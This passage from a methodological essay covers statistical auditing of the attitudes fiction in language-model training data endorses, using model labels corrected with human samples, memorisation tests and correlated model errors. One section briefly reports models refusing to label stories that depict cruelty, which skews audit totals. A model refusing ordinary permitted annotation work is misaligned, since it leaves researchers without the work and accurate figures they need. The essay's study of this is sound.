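which here is 2.9 points either way. The 500 human labels alone would give about 4.0 points, and people would have to label around 950 stories to match the combined estimate. The model's labels are in effect worth 450 human ones.

With large enough samples, an interval calculated this way contains the true share at least 95 per cent of the time, even if the model is poor, though a poor model makes the interval wider. This holds only if the human-labelled works are a random sample from the same population as the rest, and if nobody used them to train the model or adjust the prompt. A published test set of classic novels meets neither condition for a web corpus. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the two populations differ, but the auditor has to know something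 about how they differ.

A bad enough model can make this estimate less precise than human labels alone. For the slavery classifier, reaching a standard error of 0.05 points would take about 79,000 human labels, compared with 4,000 if the auditor left the classifier out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that avoids this by multiplying every model label by a number λ:

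θ = λ × (average of *f* over the *N* works) + (average of *Y* − λ*f* over the *n* works)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with the best λ it is never worse than an estimate from human labels alone. For the slavery classifier, the best λ is about 0.04, which saves only about 3 per cent of the human labels.

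Design-based supervised learning, the subject of *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), lets the auditor send some works to people more often than others, as long as the auditor sets and records each work's chance of selection. It gives every work a corrected label:

corrected label = *f* + (*R* / π) × (*Y* − *f*)

Here π is the probability that a work is sent to a human reader, and *R* is 1 if it was sent and 0 if it wasn't. Works that no human read keep the model's label.

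An auditor might have people read one in 50 of the flagged passages and one in 1,000 of the others. If a reader finds that a flag is false, the passage gets the corrected label 1 + 50 × (0 − 1), or −49, because it stands for 50 flagged passages. A passage where the reader finds an endorsement the classifier missed gets 0 + 1,000 × (1 − 0), or 1,000. These numbers are meaningless for a single passage, but their average over the corpus is an unbiased estimate of the share of passages that contain an endorsement. Researchers can also use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to test whether endorsement of revenge has declined since 1900.

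In theory, this sampling plan needs about 1,400 human labels to reach a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 4,000 for a simple random sample. But about 980 of the 1,400 go to unflagged passages, where only one in 5,000 endorses slavery, so roughly four times out of five people would find no endorsements there. When people find no cases in *n* random passages, the true share could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, which here is 0.3 per cent. The auditor would then have a good estimate of the endorsements the classifier caught but almost no information about those it missed.

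*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* reports that design-based supervised learning had low bias across 18 social science classification tasks, and that its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. It also warns that the method is sensitive to errors in the human labels, and that accurate labels may be impossible to get in some settings. This may be true of endorsement, since careful readers can disagree about it. The auditor can still set *Y* to the share of readers who saw endorsement, but the result would then estimate how a certain group of readers interprets the corpus.

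### How the choice of model changes the totals

Without a correction of this kind, two auditors with different models could report opposite findings. In the test by Chetvergov and colleagues, which had equal numbers of texts for each of Schwartz's ten values, SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71 per cent of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66 per cent of the stimulation texts as hedonism. If they made no other mistakes, they would report the following shares:

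| | True share | SOLAR-10.7B | Granite-3.3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism (pleasure) | 10% | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| Stimulation (novelty and excitement) | 10% | 17.1% | 3.4% |

An auditor would conclude that the texts are about excitement if they used SOLAR, and about pleasure if they used Granite. Many models shared other errors, so averaging several models wouldn't remove them. Universalism made up only 5.8 per cent of the labels across the 20 models with reliable output.

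Prompt wording can have a similar effect. GPT-4o's focalization labels, for example, changed much more when Hicke and colleagues reworded the prompt than when they repeated it. Getting steady answers from repeated runs of one prompt is therefore weak evidence that another reasonable prompt would give the same total.

If two auditors using different models each corrected their totals with a random sample of human-labeled texts, their estimates would agree on average, and the worse model would only give a wider interval. They would still have to choose a model and a prompt before seeing the final results, because each corrected estimate varies by chance. An auditor who tried ten prompts and reported the most striking total would be selecting for that chance variation.

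Some researchers instead ask whether a model is good enough to replace a human annotator. One fair test is to leave out one annotator at a time and compare how well that annotator and the model each match the rest. This avoids the uneven comparison in Mitran and colleagues' folktale study.

But a model can pass such a test and still give the wrong totals. Suppose a reader and a model each match the other readers on 88 per cent of stories. If the reader's errors fall equally in both directions, they cancel out, but if the model always errs towards "approves", its total for that label is 12 percentage points too high.

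### Passages from one book, and books of different kinds

Statistical formulas usually assume that each labelled item is an independent draw. Passages from the same novel are not independent, because they share an author, a narrator, usually an attitude, and whatever features cause the model to mislabel them. A single novel narrated by an ironic slaveholder could produce hundreds of false flags.

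Survey statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if passages from the same book are no more alike than passages from different books and 1 if they are identical. If people label *m* passages from each book, the sample is worth only

(number of passages) / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent passages. Say that people label 20 passages from each of 100 novels and ρ is 0.3. The 2,000 passages are then worth about 300, and an auditor who ignored this would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Labelling more passages from the same 100 novels would never bring the sample's worth above 333. One passage from each of 2,000 novels would be worth the full 2,000, although a lone passage is often too little text for judging endorsement.

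Books can resemble each other too. A web crawl may contain many copies of one story, and thousands of fan fiction writers may share a set of characters and a view of who deserves forgiveness. Grouping all works by one author, or about one fictional world, is safer when calculating the interval.

Error rates also vary between kinds of fiction. BookNLP's scores differed widely even among the novels in one test set. The public test sets are mostly classics, while much of the fiction on the web is probably fan fiction, serials and other amateur work.

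Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of both classics and fan fiction endorse revenge. A model has a sensitivity of 80 per cent on both, but its specificity is 99 per cent on classics and 95 per cent on fan fiction, where it often misreads in-jokes. It will flag 8.9 per cent of the classics and 12.5 per cent of the fan fiction. If the auditor corrects both figures with the error rates measured on classics, the estimate for classics will correctly be 10 per cent, but the estimate for fan fiction will be 14.6 per cent. The auditor would then report that fan fiction is nearly 50 per cent more likely to endorse revenge, although the whole difference would come from the model's errors.

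Russell and colleagues' results depend on a similar assumption. Gemini labelled the protagonist morally ambivalent in 59 per cent of the human-written stories and 38 per cent of the model-written ones. This large gap may well be real, but Gemini could apply the label more readily to one kind of story than the other, and a human check on 12 stories is too small to rule that out.

### A sampling design for an audit

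No published study seems to have combined all of this for fiction. The following design would estimate how much of a corpus's fiction endorses a fairly common attitude, such as approval of revenge. A university team with a good grant should be able to carry it out.

1. The auditors remove duplicates and reassemble whole works, since a crawl may store each chapter of a serial as a separate document.
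2. A small classifier finds likely fiction and sorts it into published novels, short stories and folktales, fan fiction, and web serials. People check a random sample of the text that it rejected, to see how much fiction it missed.
3. The auditors choose 2,500 works of each kind by picking tokens at random and taking the work that contains each one. A long work is therefore more likely to enter the sample, in proportion to its share of the training text. (A very long serial may come up twice, and then counts twice.)
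4. A language model reads each work in full and fills in the five fields, using three wordings of the prompt. The auditors write the prompts using a separate pilot set and average the three answers.
5. The auditors pick 200 works of each kind at random from the sample. Three people read each one without seeing the model's labels, and the share who say that the work endorses revenge becomes its human label.
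6. The auditors correct the model's total separately for each kind of fiction, then combine the four results according to how many tokens each kind contributes.

Sampling works in proportion to their token counts makes the estimates reflect the text the language model trains on. If every work counted equally, a 2,000-token story would have the same weight as a serial a thousand times as long, which would suit a question about writers but not one about training data.

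If the works average 50,000 words, or 65,000 tokens, three readings of all 10,000 works by Sonnet would cost $3,900, not counting output tokens. The human labels would cost far more. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 200 minutes per work, so three readings each of 800 works would take 8,000 hours, or $200,000 at an assumed $25 an hour. The annotators of TUNA, the collection of unreliable narrators, needed only 172 hours for 817 texts because most of the texts were short.

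If the model erred about as often as in the example of the lying hero, the estimate would be accurate to within about 5 points for each kind of fiction, and to within about 2.5 points for all four together if they were of similar size. A pilot with 30 or 40 works of each kind would show whether those error rates are realistic, and the auditors could use it to decide how many readers to hire. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for that calculation.

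To save money, the auditors would do better to have people read fewer whole works and to accept a wider interval. Summaries or extracts would also save money, but they can omit the irony, the narrator's comments or the ending. Very long serials are an exception, because reading 2 million words for one label is impractical. For those, people could read one complete storyline, and the model should label the same storyline so that the two labels describe the same text.

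This design can't produce a useful estimate for an attitude found in only one work in 1,000. Almost half the time, the 800 works that people read would contain no example, and the auditors could say only that the share is probably below 3 / 800, or about 0.4 per cent. They could also have people read every work that the model flagged in the larger sample of 10,000. If the readers confirmed eight of those, at least 0.08 per cent of the sample would endorse the attitude. The auditors could then report that the true share probably lies between 0.08 and 0.4 per cent, and give the eight works as examples that anyone could check.

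## Using a model trained on fiction to audit fiction

A language model that labels fiction learned to read partly from fiction, and it may have trained on some of the very books an auditor gives it. This makes the audit look circular. The charge of circularity covers four separate problems:

- The model may know a famous book and its critics, and so do well on classics and worse on unknown work.
- An attitude that is common in fiction may look so normal that the model doesn't report it.
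- Post-training may make the model too ready to see moral lessons or unwilling to discuss dark material.
- A small classifier that learns from a larger model's labels may copy the larger model's mistakes.

### Books the model already knows

Michel and colleagues used Llama 3 8b to match quotations to speakers in novels, and tested whether it was relying on memory of the books. In passages from each novel, they replaced the speaker's name with one that appears nowhere in the book, so Captain Wentworth in Jane Austen's *Persuasion* became Captain Stone. They then gave the model the title, the author and the altered passage, and asked who was speaking. A model working from the passage would answer "Captain Stone", so the answer "Captain Wentworth" would have to come from memory of the book.

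| Novel | Gave the original name | Gave the new name |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Innocence* | 27% | 50% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 23% | 59% |
| *Persuasion* | 11% | 62% |
| *The Invisible Man* | 6% | 88% |
| *The Man Who Was Thursday* | 0% | 67% |
| *Dark Corners*, published after the model's training | 0% | 84% |

The prompt included a statement that the model had seen the book in training and a request for the "true" speaker, which encouraged the model to use its memory. Llama still gave the new name more often than the original for every novel in the test. Its accuracy in attributing quotations correlated with how often it relied on the passage (0.52), but barely with how well it remembered the novel (0.09).

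The annotators' answers might also have been in the model's training data. The annotations for 22 of the novels came out in July 2022, before Llama's training cutoff, and those for six others came out after it. Michel and colleagues paired each of the six with one of the 22 that the model seemed to have learned roughly as well. They wrote out a sample of annotations from each novel as plain text and measured the probability the model assigned to the least likely tokens, a method called Min-K%. If Llama had been trained on the earlier annotations, it should have assigned higher probabilities to those tokens. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.3), though six pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

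A memory test can also fail to detect that a model knows a book. An older test hides a character's name in a short passage and asks the model to supply it. GPT-4 had scored 42 per cent on this test for *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, but Llama got none right. When Michel and colleagues changed the names in the same novel, however, Llama gave the original name 22 per cent of the time.

Fame strongly affects what a model remembers. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) showed Llama 3 8b single sentences of 20 to 50 words from novels by 27 authors and asked who wrote them. With no training on the task, it named the right author 33 per cent of the time. Flan-T5 XL, an older Google model, attributed only one sentence correctly. Llama did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages (a correlation of 0.65). It correctly attributed 88 per cent of the sentences by Charles Dickens,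 but only 1.3 per cent of those by Marie Corelli, a Victorian bestseller whom few people read now. Llama could have got some of the Dickens sentences right by guessing Dickens whenever a sentence sounded Victorian, but answering Dickens every time would give an overall accuracy of only about 4 per cent.

Hicke and Mimno then trained both models on labelled sentences. Llama's score fell to 44 per cent for Dickens and rose to 62 per cent for Corelli. Flan-T5 XL, which had shown almost no sign of memorisation, got over half of the sentences right. So a model can learn to recognise an author's style from examples without having memorised the books.

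Michel and colleagues' result is reassuring about quotations but less so about endorsement. A speaker's name is usually somewhere on the page, so a model rarely has to recall it from training. The evidence for what a novel endorses is scattered through the book, and for a classic, hundreds of critics have published conclusions that a model could recall instead. Renaming the characters may not prevent a model from recognising such a book. When Hicke and Mimno masked every proper noun, the trained Llama's accuracy fell by only about 9 per cent on average.

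A better test for endorsement would change what the book endorses. Researchers could rewrite the last part of *Huckleberry Finn* so that Huck posts his letter, Jim goes back to Miss Watson, and the story rewards Huck for it. If a model still labelled the work as rejecting slavery, its answer would be based on the novel's reputation. *MORABLES* includes altered versions of its questions about fables, partly to detect models that have seen the originals. The best models contradicted their own answers in roughly 20 per cent of cases, depending on how the question framed the moral choice.

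Auditors can also use their existing human labels to check whether the model relies on memory, by comparing its error rates on famous and obscure works. To find out which works the model learned about in training, they could borrow two prompts from *Beyond Math* (2024). Both give a model some dialogue and ask it to identify the characters. One tells it to recall the names directly, without reasoning, and the other to work from the characters' relationships, personalities and major events. A model that succeeds with the first prompt probably learned about the book in training, although it may have reasoned despite the instruction. Works published after the model's training data ended are the safest comparison, since neither they nor their reviews can be in that data.

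### Attitudes too common to notice

In many romances, a man keeps courting a woman who has turned him down, and the ending rewards him. A model asked which values such a story endorses might answer "love" and "perseverance" without mentioning that the story treats a refusal as something to overcome. If the model was trained on thousands of these romances, it may have learned that courtship works this way.

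This kind of blind spot would distort an audit's most important results. Suppose 40 per cent of stories portray the persistent suitor approvingly and 12 per cent portray revenge approvingly. If the model detects a quarter of the first group and all of the second, the audit will report 10 per cent and 12 per cent, and revenge will look like the more common value.

Models plausibly have such blind spots, but the evidence is indirect. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the effect of pretraining on narrative as a subject for future research. Other work shows that models from different companies can share biases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine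 were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of the errors on those items came from answering "contradiction" too readily. But the test doesn't show where this tendency came from, and comparing two sentences is much simpler than judging what a story endorses.

Narrower questions should help. An auditor can ask the model whether a character keeps pursuing someone who has refused, and then whether the story rewards it. This way, the model can report the behaviour even if it wouldn't have flagged it unprompted. The auditor still has to think of the question, though, and may overlook it because they probably grew up reading the same romances the model was trained on.

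### What post-training might change

Post-training can teach a model to give wholesome answers, which may lead it to find a lesson in every story. It can also teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so the model may decline to describe a story that presents cruelty as enjoyable. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 rated folktales as having more moral content than human readers did, but post-training is only one possible cause.

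*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests how a bias like this could arise. It examined preference models, which developers use in post-training to predict which of two answers people will like. Certain surface features of an answer had an average correlation of 0.36 with the preference models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models favoured features that people slightly disliked. Developers could end up teaching other models to moralise in the same way, but these correlations concern the style of chatbot answers, not judgements about stories.

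Post-training might also lead different companies' models to make the same errors, since the companies use similar methods. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested this on three small open models, using a correlation that is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated and 1 if the models are always wrong on the same items. After training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This counts against the idea that such training is enough to make errors coincide. However, the models' accuracy rose only from 61.3 to 62.0 per cent, so the training may have been too light to have much effect.

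Researchers could test this directly by having the same model label the same stories before and after post-training. Several developers release both versions of their open models, so researchers wouldn't need a company's help. The earlier version doesn't follow instructions well, so researchers would show both versions a few labelled stories and compare the probabilities each assigns to "approves" and "condemns". If only the later version labelled stories as having a moral when readers thought they had none, post-training would be the likely cause.

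Refusals are easier to detect but can distort an audit just as much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stories endorse cruelty, and a model refuses to label 40 of those and 45 of the others. Of the 915 it does label, 60 endorse cruelty, so the audit reports 6.6 per cent instead of 10 even if every label is correct. Auditors should count refusals separately and give those stories to human readers or to a model that does not refuse them.

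### Mistakes that a small classifier inherits

A distilled classifier such as NarraBERT learns from a larger model's labels, including the wrong ones. Random mistakes in those labels do limited harm because they have no pattern for the classifier to learn. Consistent mistakes are worse because if the larger model labels every ironic narrator as sincere, for example, the classifier will learn to do the same.

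Comparing the classifier with the larger model won't reveal this. Suppose the larger model is right on 85 per cent of stories for a yes-or-no label, and the classifier gives the same answer on 95 per cent. The classifier's accuracy could be anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent, depending on how often it is right when the two disagree. The 95 per cent agreement could make the classifier look more accurate than it is, so people have to check its labels directly.

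Researchers have already seen inherited errors in toxicity scoring. Perspective API is a free tool from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores how toxic a comment is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. Researchers used it to filter training data for language models in 29 of those papers and to evaluate language models in 61. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using one tool to supply labels, filter text and grade the resulting models rewarded the tool's errors instead of catching them.

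For example, Jigsaw found in its own early tests that the tool scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. A filter with this flaw removes ordinary sentences about gay men. A model trained on what is left will probably write fewer of them, and the same tool will then rate that model as less toxic.

A filter that misread ironic narrators as sincere could remove satire from a training corpus. A model trained on that corpus would have fewer examples of irony to learn from and might become worse at recognising it. If so, its labels would match the filter's more often.

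Perspective also changed without much notice. When researchers rescored one set of prompts with a later version, it labelled 49 per cent fewer of them toxic. Jigsaw is closing the tool at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to reproduce the old scores. An auditor who wants others to check the labels should use a model with publicly downloadable weights and record the exact version.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

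Agreement between two models does not show that their labels are accurate, because the models can make the same errors. Suppose that two models are each right on 80 per cent of stories for a yes-or-no label. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 per cent and both are wrong on 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent. If the models are identical, they agree on every story but are still right on only 80 per cent.

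| Correlation between their errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.34 | 79% | 88% |
| 0.56 | 86% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

As the models' errors become more alike, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The middle rows use correlations from real tests. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.34 between models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies, when they judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

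The formula that discounts passages from the same book also works for a panel of models, with ρ as the average correlation between their errors. It makes the three leading models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2, and adding more models with the same average correlation, 0.39, could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. Kohli calculated that nine independent models of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

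An auditor who counts every model's vote as a separate observation will therefore be too confident. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad chatbot answers in samples of 100 pairs, with ten sets of votes on each pair. In one category, 28 per cent of the samples showed a significant difference when the researchers counted all 1,000 votes separately, but not when they counted each pair once.

Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. This agreement was more common between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

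Asking one model repeatedly is no better. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers to graduate-level science questions that students had put to several models 50 times each. In 77 per cent of cases, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and in almost half of those cases the agreed answer was wrong. A smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Ding suggests that post-training may lead a model to settle on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but didn't test this.

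None of these tasks involved judging what a story endorses, so the correlations for endorsement could be higher or lower. Models can disagree about stories, as GPT-4o and Gemini did when they counted values. Disagreement is more useful than agreement because, if a yes-or-no question has one right answer, at least one of the models must be wrong.

### What human labels can fix

A model can recognise a value without sharing or rejecting it, just as historians can identify a defence of slavery without being tempted by it. Contrary to the charge of circularity, then, learning from fiction doesn't disqualify a model from judging fiction. Reading a lot of fiction also helps, since a reader who had never met an unreliable narrator would probably take what Swift's narrators say at face value.

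Even if the training did distort the labels, people could measure the distortion. Suppose a model labels 10 per cent of stories as approving of the persistent suitor, while people who read a random sample label 40 per cent that way. The auditor can use the difference to correct the total without knowing whether the model relied on memory, had a blind spot, learned to avoid the subject in post-training or inherited the error from another model. Circularity is therefore no reason to give up on an audit, although how well the correction works depends on the readers.

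Human readers learned about stories from fiction too. If they also notice approval of the suitor in only 10 per cent of stories, the model will seem to agree with them closely, and the comparison will reveal no error to correct. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) argues that a model's labels gain support if the model matches people about as well as people match one another, and if both struggle with the same texts. Passing this test is reasonable evidence that the model reads as people do, but a model that shared the readers' blind spot would also pass.

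By the same measure, Kohli found that the human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators on three datasets, and the nine models to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent models. This seems to suggest that people are more independent than models, but the comparison can't detect a blind spot that most people share, because the right answer to each question was whatever most of 100 people had said.

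Such a reading may not be a mistake. If readers construct the implied author, and no reader sees the suitor's story as endorsing his behaviour, it's hard to say in what sense the work endorses it. Still, a critic could point to the ending and persuade readers that they had missed the endorsement. It is safest to describe the human labels as a record of what a particular group of readers noticed.

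Readers also disagree. *Observational Equivalence* points out that when a model's label differs from a person's, either may be wrong, or the text may support both answers. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) had people and models label evaluative language in sentences, and concluded that neither set of labels was reliable enough to train a classifier. It cites earlier work in which annotators agreed least when a text only implied an attitude. A text always implies its implied author's judgement rather than stating it, so endorsement is likely to be among the hardest cases. The 2026 study's labels were also hard to assess because it was unclear which part of a sentence an annotator had reacted to. Auditors could avoid this by asking readers to mark the passages that decided their answer.

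*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models tend to agree with each other more than people do, so replacing people with models on contested questions can hide important disagreements.

Disagreement among readers can also make models look more alike than they are. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. These differences correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. But they subtracted the same human rating from every model's rating of a match, so any quirk in it makes all the models seem wrong in the same direction. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', the differences would correlate at 0.5 even if the models' own errors were unrelated.

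Models are sometimes right when they disagree with a human label. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. In some cases the models had agreed on an answer because the test was flawed. If several models disagree with the readers about a story, an auditor could ask new readers to label it without telling them how the models or earlier readers had answered. The auditor would also have to recheck some of the other stories. Otherwise labels would change only where the models disagreed with them, and the human labels would gradually move towards the models' answers.

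Finally, there are too few readers to check the model well on rare kinds of work. If people label 800 works and one in 50 has a narrator whom the work doesn't endorse, they will read about 16 such works. If the model misreads eight of those, its true error rate for them could be anywhere from about 28 to 72 per cent. Those eight mistakes would shift the overall total by at most one percentage point, so the total could be accurate even if the model misread half of these works.

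### Choosing different models and different readers

Using models from several developers sometimes reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models on their main test, with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies.

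Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap much more. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. Their different error rates partly explain this, because two models that are wrong 11 and 34 per cent of the time can't have a correlation above about 0.5. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent models, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

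An auditor might therefore do better to use the small models to find stories that need a human reader than to give them a vote. Readers would still need to check a random sample of the stories on which every model agreed, since any shared mistakes would be there. More complex ways of combining votes don't seem to help much. The established methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and nine independent models, even when given the correct answers.

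Training an annotator without fiction would be a more drastic solution, and probably a bad one. Tice and colleagues trained models without text about AI, so removing one kind of text is possible. But Hartmann and colleagues say that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at understanding it, so a model trained without romances might well misread them.

A filtered model could still be useful as a comparison. Researchers could train two small models that differed only in whether their data included romances, then train both to label endorsement using the same human examples. If the model trained on romances missed more stories that endorse a persistent suitor, that would be direct evidence that the romances had caused a blind spot. If both models missed them equally often, the cause would probably be the human examples or something else in the shared training data.

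Readers from several cultures could notice attitudes that one group takes for granted. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends comparing models with diverse human perspectives instead of a single set of labels. Auditors should report each group's answers separately, because an average would hide the cases where one group sees endorsement and another doesn't. They would also have to check that the groups didn't disagree just because of language. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* lists as a limitation that all its annotators were non-native speakers of English. At the reading speed and wages assumed for the earlier audit, each extra group would cost about $50,000, with three people reading each of 200 works.

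### Planting stories with known answers

Auditors could also write stories that endorse a particular value, hide them among the texts to be labelled, and count how many the model finds. This method is especially helpful for rare attitudes. If one passage in 1,000 endorses slavery, people would have to read about 200,000 random passages to find 200 examples. With 200 planted stories, an auditor could estimate a sensitivity of 80 per cent to within about 5.5 points. As in the paired test suggested earlier for cruel scenes, each planted story should have a counterpart that condemns the same conduct.

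The estimate applies only to stories like the planted ones. People who set out to write a story that endorses something may make the endorsement too obvious. Stories written by a language model would be worse, since the model might express approval in just the way that it and similar models recognise. Human writers should write them without seeing the labelling prompt and imitate the range of fiction in the corpus, including fan fiction and web serials. Readers would then check that the stories come across as intended. However, if the auditors kept only the stories that every reader understood, they would keep the easy ones and overestimate the model's sensitivity. The auditors should also keep the stories unpublished so that later models can't train on them.

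Planted stories could even test for attitudes that are too common to notice. One story might follow a man who keeps proposing to a woman until she accepts, and another a man who keeps offering to buy a neighbour's house until she sells. Both would present the refusals in the same way and end happily. If a model labelled the second story as treating refusal as something to overcome, but not the first, familiarity with romances would be a likely explanation. The auditors could also give the two stories to different readers. If the readers' labels differed in the same way, they couldn't correct the model's.
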